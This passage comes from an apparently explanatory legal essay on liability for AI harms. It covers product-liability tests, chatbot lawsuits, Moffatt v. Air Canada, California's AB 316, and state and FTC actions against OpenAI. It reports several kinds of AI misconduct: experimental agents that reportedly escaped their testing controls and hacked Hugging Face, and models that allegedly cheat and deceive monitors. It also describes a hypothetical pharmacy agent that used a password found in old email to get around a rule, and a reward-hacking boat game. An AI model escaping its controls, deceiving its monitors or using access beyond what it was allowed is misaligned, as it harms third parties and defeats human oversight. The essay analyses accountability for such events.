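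Some states use other tests. In a 2014 opinion, Pennsylvania's highest court declined to adopt the Third Restatement, though it acknowledged that some of the Restatement's principles had informed its thinking. In California, an injured person can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. She can also show that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Clune (2024), in the Fordham Law Review, defends the consumer expectations test, arguing in part that product liability was supposed to be distinct from negligence and that the Third Restatement doesn't keep the two separate.

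Everyday labels could have some legal effect under the consumer expectations test. If everyone has heard that chatbots "hallucinate", a defendant can argue that ordinary consumers expect some false answers. The argument would be stronger for a general chatbot than for one branded by a pharmacy.

### One wrong answer or a flawed design

A false answer from a language model usually fits design defect better than manufacturing defect. Every copy of Tessaly's model contains the same numbers, set by training, so every copy has the same tendency to get doses wrong. Marlow's customer used the same model as other customers that day, not a bad copy.

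She might argue that Tessaly intended the model to give correct doses, so any wrong dose departs from the intended design. But every manufacturer intends its product to be safe, and if that intention counted as the design, every design defect would also be a manufacturing defect. Her argument would be stronger if Tessaly had written down a precise requirement, such as never stating more than the maximum dose on the label.

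Randomness makes the categories harder to apply. A language model typically assigns probabilities to possible next words and then picks among them partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a thousand customers type the same question about the same painkiller, and the chatbot gives 980 of them the right dose and 20 of them double that dose. The 20 wrong answers resemble 20 bad bottles among a thousand from a factory, each of which would have a manufacturing defect.

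If each bad answer is a manufacturing defect, any of the 20 who were injured can win, however careful the firms were and whatever a dose check would have cost. If the defect is in the design, they will all win or all lose, depending on whether a reasonable alternative design existed.

The factory comparison fails, though, because a bad bottle differs physically from a good one, whereas the chatbot is the same after a wrong answer as it was before. Treating each answer as a separate product would be difficult because an answer is information, which American courts generally don't treat as a product. Removing the randomness from the answers wouldn't necessarily help customers. If the most probable answer to a question worded a certain way is wrong, a chatbot that always gives its most probable answer will be wrong for everyone who words the question that way.

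Some lawyers think the design test is also hard to apply to language models. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that no particular piece of programming corresponds to a particular output. It quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, on what such a system does: "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level, why". This isn't a serious obstacle for the customer, because she doesn't have to find the faulty part of the model. The dose check she proposes works on the chatbot's answers and would catch a double dose whatever had produced it.

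### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, so the customer's case may depend more on whether a chatbot is a product than on any word a newspaper uses. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property and includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar enough way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is unclear whether strict liability will extend to language models, because courts have typically treated software as a service.

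An older case bears on whether Marlow's customer could claim strict liability. Two mushroom pickers relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable for them. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and compared the charts to a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might be more like the charts. A dosing chatbot resembles the book because it gives advice in sentences, and the charts because customers use it as an instrument.

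The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service. When deciding such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true.

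Conway did not accept that argument, but she separated what the characters said from how the company had built the app. Garcia's complaints about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide concerned content. She also complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, didn't let users exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects like these, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the design had made the harmful conversations possible, even if the conversations did the harm.

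She drew on a 2022 Florida case against the ride-hailing company Lyft, in which a man hit by a Lyft driver argued that the company's app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the alleged defect was in the app itself rather than in any idea it expressed.

If other judges follow Conway, a complaint about design, such as "Marlow let the chatbot answer dosing questions without checking the answers against a table," will be much less likely to be dismissed than a complaint about content, such as "The chatbot told her to take eight grams." Critics of the labels want reporters to write about the firm's decisions, and this rule gives the lawyers for Marlow's customer a financial reason to do the same.

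The alleged defect in *Garcia* also included human-like behaviour, such as stuttering, saying "Uhm" and showing animated dots that imitate typing. Plaintiffs also use human-like language when it helps their case. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman who died allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication and was effectively practising medicine without a licence. Only a person can hold a medical licence, so the parents are treating the program as a doctor in order to blame the firm that made it.

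*Garcia* is a limited precedent. The title of the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* overstates the ruling, since Conway's reasoning covered certain claims about one app at an early stage. The case then settled along with others in four states, according to scenarica, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the ruling as confirmation that courts are applying the approach they developed for social media to AI. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, is more doubtful that such early wins will last and thinks they may give plaintiffs false hope, though he also considers the possibility that lawsuits could extinguish the AI industry.

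### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT that included discussion of methods. His parents sued OpenAI that August. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* includes counts for design defect and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. These counts don't depend on any claim that ChatGPT malfunctioned.

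A plaintiff without access to the developer's code can propose an alternative design by pointing to a safeguard the developer already has. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint says that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If so, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that blocking was impossible, though it could still argue that the two tasks differ. Refusing to print song lyrics harms nobody, but ending a conversation when somebody mentions suicide might leave that person worse off. According to BAM Law's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen's ChatGPT Use*, the teenager's parents also object to features that kept users engaged, including ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and its human-like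 manner.

In February 2026 a California judge grouped *Raine* with similar suits as the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). That title doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings in the same proceeding, according to National Law Review. The group began with twelve cases. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen by late July and that lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. The families were still in court in San Francisco on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

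On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the ten counts are for product liability, two are for negligence and four are for deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The other two allege fraudulent misrepresentation and a public nuisance. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in similar earlier cases, as Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) notes.

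Florida's complaint against OpenAI is partly about how the company described its errors. In its announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT is prone to "dangerous errors that the company has actively downplayed". The announcement doesn't identify the wording at issue. But a state could cite a mild label as evidence of deception if a firm habitually uses it for a failure it knows to be dangerous.

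The case moved to federal court over the summer and came before Judge Aileen Cannon, and Florida asked for it to be returned to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). A federal judge returned it in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Florida asked for an emergency order that would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from a third party (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

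Florida used the behaviour of OpenAI's agents as a reason to restrict the company. According to Sutton's (2026) summary in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, the motion cites incidents in which AI systems "broke free of their programmed constraints" and hacked into other organizations' servers, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge. This is close to the rogue label, and Florida argues that a company that can't control its systems needs somebody else to control it. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*, report that the attorney general, James Uthmeier, told OpenAI the same day to "stop pretending it's human". He evidently saw no conflict between calling ChatGPT a product and describing OpenAI's systems as having broken free.

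Eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their suits also raise the danger of "rogue" agents and cite OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack. These examples show that calling an AI "rogue" doesn't automatically protect its developer, at least when the people using the word have already decided to sue.

### The European rule on obvious malfunctions

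The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) settles some questions that American courts are still debating. It defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet, and its preamble mentions AI systems. Member states must adopt the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. If Marlow had launched its chatbot in Vienna in November, the launch date could determine which rules applied, unless a later update had substantially changed the chatbot.

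Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider several factors, including how the product may change as it learns. The directive doesn't use the three American categories, so a customer in Vienna wouldn't have to decide whether a random wrong answer was a flaw in design or in manufacture. Tessaly could be liable as the maker of a component, and Marlow as a manufacturer if it had put its own name on the chatbot.

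A malfunction helps the injured person more in Europe than under section 3 of the Restatement. Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, unless the defendant proves otherwise. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An American jury may infer a defect from a malfunction but doesn't have to.

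A double dose is less obvious than an exploding bottle, because somebody has to look up the right dose to notice the error. Marlow could also argue, as in America, that an occasional false answer is normal for a language model. If the presumption failed for either reason, a court would still have to presume a defect if the firm didn't disclose evidence as ordered, or if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and the claimant showed that a defect was likely. These rules help customers who don't have the firm's records, a problem that no choice of words can solve.

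Even in Europe, the law still separates products from information. The preamble excludes information, such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court decided that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Marlow could argue that its chatbot is like the column. The customer would answer that a columnist wrote the advice and the newspaper only printed it, whereas Marlow's software produced the dose itself.

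### State of the art, misuse and free speech

A firm can defend itself by showing that nobody knew how to make the product safer. In American design cases, this usually means showing that a safer design wasn't practical when the firm sold the product. The European defence is narrower because the firm must prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, so its own ignorance is not enough. Member states may exclude this defence, and Finland and Luxembourg excluded it entirely under the 1985 directive.

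The defence is the closest product law comes to the everyday meaning of "glitch", a fault nobody could have foreseen. It would help Marlow little, because Marlow knew the error rate before it launched the chatbot and could have bought dose-checking software. Tessaly has a better argument, because no developer can make a general model that is both useful and always right. A plaintiff could respond that Artificial Analysis found widely varying error rates among leading models. Tessaly could reply that the models with lower rates may also answer fewer questions correctly.

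Misuse is another common defence. OpenAI raised it in *Raine*, along with limits on its liability, according to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The defence works best when the misuse was unforeseeable, since a manufacturer generally has to plan for the mistakes and abuses it can expect, such as drivers speeding. OpenAI made a related argument after a gunman who had used ChatGPT killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. It said that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The strength of that argument depends on what he typed and whether OpenAI should have had a system to notice it. Marlow's overdose involves no misuse, because the customer asked a pharmacy about a medicine and followed the answer.

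American defendants can also invoke free speech. In *Garcia*, the companies compared Character.AI to video games and social media, which have constitutional protection. Conway allowed them to argue on behalf of users, who may have a right to receive speech, and noted that the chatbot is not a "person" with its own rights. But she found that the companies hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She was "not prepared" to hold that they were at that stage, which left the question open. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, calls her analysis cursory. The same dispute has arisen in the Florida State University case, where a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

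Agentive wording may suit this defence, because "The chatbot told her" describes a speaker, while "Marlow left out a dose check" describes a machine with a missing part. Conway looked past such resemblances and asked how a chatbot's output communicates ideas, so the wording alone probably wouldn't persuade a judge like her. It matters more in plaintiffs' complaints. A customer who sues over the missing dose check can say that she isn't asking the court to punish anyone for speech, and that Marlow could still publish whatever it liked about painkillers.

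## Whether a company can blame its AI: negligence, agency and enforcement

Marlow's customer could also sue over the firms' conduct, whether or not a court treats the chatbot as a product. In such a case, a firm has more reason to argue that the AI acted on its own. The best-known example of a similar argument comes from a dispute over plane tickets.

### The chatbot on Air Canada's website

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight to Toronto. The chatbot's reply was that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and a page linked in the reply contradicted it. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, applied for the discount and didn't get it. An airline employee admitted that the reply had contained "misleading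 words".

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. He wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

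Later accounts often attribute the words "separate legal entity" to the airline, but they are Rivers's paraphrase. The argument he reports is also odd because a company is normally responsible for what its employees and agents tell customers in the course of their work, so calling the chatbot an agent should have hurt the airline's case.

To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this led to a loss. Rivers found all five. He saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. The airline had not told the tribunal anything about what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers decided the case without knowing whether a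 language model had made up the answer or an employee had typed it into a script.

The Moffatt decision is a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that it doesn't come from a court, and the academic lawyer Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. An employee represented Air Canada, which relied on contract terms that it never supplied. A company with more at stake would argue its case better.

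### An agent that exceeds its instructions

A company might argue from the law of agency, which makes an employer liable for what employees do within the scope of their duties. *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, raises the question of whether the owners of a "rogue AI" will claim that it acted outside that scope.

The agent at Marlow logged in as the pharmacist and approved a backlog of prescriptions. If a human assistant had done this, a court might well hold Marlow liable, because she was doing Marlow's work, though in a forbidden way. If she had instead used the password to steal drugs and sell them, Marlow would be more likely to escape liability. Calling the agent "rogue" makes it sound like the thief, when it behaved more like the overeager assistant.

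The argument also requires a court to treat software as something like an employee. If the agent is only a tool, it has no duties to exceed, and the court will look at what Marlow did with it. Even if the court accepted Marlow's argument, the patient could still claim that Marlow had supervised the agent badly.

### What AB 316 bars

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. In civil cases, it bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". It would apply to both Tessaly and Marlow.

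Legislators acted without evidence that the defense had ever worked. The Assembly committee described it as theoretical, apparently unused in California and unlikely to work. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had won with it, and cited Air Canada as one who had tried. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have attempted the defense. Supporters at the University of San Diego (2025) told the governor that the bill merely clarified "what even the opposition agrees should be the law".

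In opposing the bill, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried specifically that a judge might read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI had behaved, even evidence that bore on foreseeability or someone else's fault. According to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), senators amended the bill on 2 September to clarify which defenses and evidence it left open. Under the final text, a defendant can still raise any other defense, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can present evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

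That is a bigger concession than it may seem. While the bill was in the Assembly, one committee said it was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had "acted unforeseeably". The enacted version lets them offer evidence for almost exactly that. If a patient sued over the prescriptions, Marlow's arguments would probably sort like this:

| Marlow's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| "The agent did it by itself, so we aren't liable." | Barred |
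| "Nobody could have foreseen that it would search old email for a password." | Allowed |
| "Tessaly knew that it had used passwords in testing and didn't tell us." | Allowed |
| "The patient took a medicine that she knew her doctor had stopped." | Allowed |

The first two arguments rest on the same facts. Marlow's lawyer can describe in detail how the agent found the password, as long as she does so to show that nobody could have predicted it. Some jurors may still take her account as the barred excuse.

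AB 316 prevents a company from blaming its AI, but it doesn't assign the blame to the company. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors who had to leave the AI out of their verdict often gave part of the AI's share of the blame to the user or the victim. The patient must also still prove every element of her claim, as the Senate committee pointed out.

### Why "nobody intended it" is no answer

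To prove negligence, she would have to show that Marlow owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach was the legal cause of her injury. The Assembly committee explains that a defendant breaches the duty by creating "an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm". She would not have to show that Marlow intended any harm, because the law treats deliberate wrongs, such as battery, as a separate category. A firm therefore can't defeat a negligence claim by pleading that nobody meant any harm, just as a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message can't.

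Courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not every detail. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist needn't have known which cyclist would be there. By that test, an overdose was foreseeable when Marlow launched the chatbot, because its error rate was already known.

The agent is a harder case. Nobody could have foreseen that it would open one particular email and find a password there, but developers have known for years that a system rewarded for reaching a goal may reach it in a way they didn't want. The Assembly committee retells a story about Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, training a program to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to drive in circles and crash into other boats because that scored more points than finishing the race. A pharmacy that gives an agent a backlog, a rule that slows it down and access to everybody's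 email could foresee that the agent might get around the rule.

To show negligence, the patient must also identify a precaution that a reasonable firm would have taken, such as blocking the agent from old email. If knowing that its AI might do something unexpected were enough to make a firm negligent, the firm would be liable for every accident, however careful it had been. The more foreseeable and serious the danger, the more precautions she can reasonably demand.

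The Assembly committee accepted that negligence may not cover every case. It expected that an AI would at some point cause harm that its owner didn't want and that nobody could trace to a human design choice, and it thought the bill could make a difference in such cases. Under the version that passed, a firm could still defend itself in those cases by showing that the harm was unforeseeable.

### California's suit against OpenAI

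Foreseeability is central to the suit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. In its second paragraph, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that news reports and OpenAI's own statements have evoked "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok", when the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to the state, it was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

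The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence, although this sounds like a negligence claim. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim generally requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack another company. Foreseeability helps the state with both, because if OpenAI could see the danger, its assurances about secure testing look more misleading and its decision to run the tests looks less reasonable.

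Some of the facts are common ground. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, and had compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own. The state alleges a good deal more:

- OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had got out of the testing environment. (Ignoring them would be worse than missing them, and the complaint doesn't choose.)
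- It misled customers and the public about how closely it monitored its tests.
- It told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.
- It obstructed the state's investigation by withholding details.

The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but don't yet claim to have proved.

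The complaint itself attributes the cyberattack to "agents" in one sentence and calls it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" in the next. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes another passage in which the models cheat, conceal things and "attempt to deceive monitors". The state objects to "rogue" but uses verbs that imply a mind, probably because a model that deceives its monitors sounds like one that needs careful testing.

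Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for each violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one, the defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had read a misleading assurance, they would owe $5 billion.

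OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes the problem harder to call unforeseeable. Pusateri said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked to address "misaligned model activity", a phrase that doesn't mention anyone's actions. But he didn't argue that the models' autonomy excuses the company. AB 316 might stop OpenAI from arguing that in court, though it's unclear how a law about harm to "the plaintiff" applies when the plaintiff is the people of California.

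In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and no court had tested the allegations. Other states are pressing OpenAI over the same attack, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15. The officials accusing OpenAI differ on what happened. Pennsylvania says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, whereas California says the company was testing it.

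### The Federal Trade Commission

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, criticized the "rogue" label two months before California did. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that at a Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson called human-like language about agents an attempt to shield companies from liability. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) summarizes his position as holding human operators accountable for "rogue" AI.

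Ferguson's comparison covers the easy case, in which a tool does what someone told it to do. OpenAI told its models to attack targets in a test, and they attacked a company outside it. A better comparison would be a chainsaw whose owner leaves it running on a slope. The owner is still responsible, but for leaving it there, so an investigator would need to find out what the owner knew about the danger. Ferguson seems to accept that such details matter, since he also said that "audit trails tell the real story". A record of who gave an agent its task and permissions would be much better evidence than anyone's choice of words.

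In 2024 Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency cancelled that order after he became chairman. The apparent conflict with his later position is easier to reconcile because Rytr's customers would have been the ones deceiving people, while OpenAI was running its own models when they broke into Hugging Face.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency had opened the inquiry before the OpenAI incident, which suggests that Ferguson's remarks did not lead to it. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*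 (Curi, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). They are requests for evidence and don't mean that the FTC has found a violation.

Curi's source said the agency had asked for marketing materials as well as records of security incidents. In a deception case, a company's earlier claims about its product may matter more than the word it used when something went wrong. If Marlow had advertised "pharmacist-quality answers", the harm from that claim could outweigh any benefit of calling the failure a "glitch".

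### Hacking without a hacker

"The AI did it by itself" comes closest to being a real defense in criminal law. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" gets into a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 2026 that hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Ohm is concerned about what a prosecutor would have to prove, though he doesn't think agents act independently of the people who make them.

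Suppose Tessaly tests an agent's hacking skills on a mock network, and the agent gets out and breaks into a hospital. The engineer who started the test intended to attack only the mock network. The agent may have picked the hospital by something like a plan, but it isn't a person. Tessaly can act and form intentions only through its staff, none of whom wanted this. So although the break-in is undisputed, there may be nobody with the intent that the statute requires. A manager who saw the agent inside the hospital's network and let it carry on would face much greater legal risk.

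The same fact can therefore help a firm under one law and hurt it under another. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. A company can hardly have intended an attack it didn't know about. But a company testing dangerous models should have been watching them, and California uses OpenAI's late discovery as evidence of poor monitoring.

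AB 316 wouldn't help the prosecutor. It is a state law about civil cases, and it only removes a defense, whereas she is missing part of what she has to prove. The Assembly committee raised a similar question about civil claims that depend on intent, such as fraud. The hospital could still sue Tessaly for negligence.

Tessaly's defense lawyer would argue that nobody directed the attack, and "went rogue" is a fair summary of that argument. She would still have to support it with the agent's instructions and logs, and it would fail if those showed that someone had directed the agent to attack the hospital. The subcommittee itself called its hearing "Rogue AI".

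### A false accusation and a page of warnings

"Hallucination" is connected to the law less directly, through developers' warnings about false answers. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

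The first of her three independent reasons was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as a statement of "actual facts", which Georgia law requires for defamation. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it and had no information from the period when the suit was filed, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. He found out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

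The second was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that the chatbot would produce falsehoods. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the judge's answer that no case makes a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Such a rule would amount to strict liability. Walters needed evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he offered none. As a public figure, he also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters didn't challenge him.

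The third reason was that Walters had lost nothing. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that he admitted this under questioning, and that he couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

So the warnings helped OpenAI, but it would have won without them. They came before the answer and affected how a reader would take it. If OpenAI had given no warning, calling the accusation a "hallucination" afterwards wouldn't have changed what Riehl could reasonably have believed when he read it.

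Moffatt and Riehl each got a false answer they could have checked, as both companies pointed out. Comparing their cases suggests how Marlow's customer would fare, though the three claims involve different law.

| | Moffatt | Riehl | Marlow's customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about errors | None mentioned in the decision | Repeated | None on the screen |
| Reason to doubt the answer | None, according to the tribunal | Several | None that she knew of |
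| Acted on the answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resulting loss | $650.88 | None | Liver damage |

She looks much more like Moffatt, though a warning on the screen would have weakened her case somewhat.

Commentators doubt that Walters's case will settle much. Goldman thinks lawsuits of this kind are pointless if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, but he considers the case too weak to establish that they are. He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry standards, since OpenAI largely sets them. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, questions whether warnings will remain as effective as people come to trust AI more. A reader in 2023 had good reason to check everything, but if models become right nearly all the time, a reasonable reader may stop checking, and the same warning would protect the company less.

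### Whether wording sways a verdict

There is very little evidence on whether any of these labels changes the outcome of a case. Rivers and the Georgia judge both explained their decisions, and neither relied on what anyone called the error. But judges' explanations may not mention everything that influenced them. Jurors seldom have to give reasons, and the mock-juror studies didn't vary the labels. Settlement terms are often confidential.

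Ferguson and Bonta evidently think the words matter, since both made a point of attacking "rogue". Their view is some evidence, because lawyers have experience of what persuades people. But one would also expect this criticism from officials speaking partly to the public, and it doesn't show how large any effect is.

Even a small effect would be worth money. Suppose Marlow's customer would win $300,000 at trial and both sides put her chances at 70 per cent. Leaving legal costs aside, the case is worth about $210,000, and they might settle near that figure. If Marlow's lawyers could lower her chances to 65 per cent by having every witness say "malfunction", the value would fall to $195,000. Nobody could detect a $15,000 difference in a single settlement, because the strength of the evidence and the patience of the parties matter far more. A researcher could test for the effect by giving several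 hundred mock jurors trial transcripts that differ only in the defense's word for the failure.
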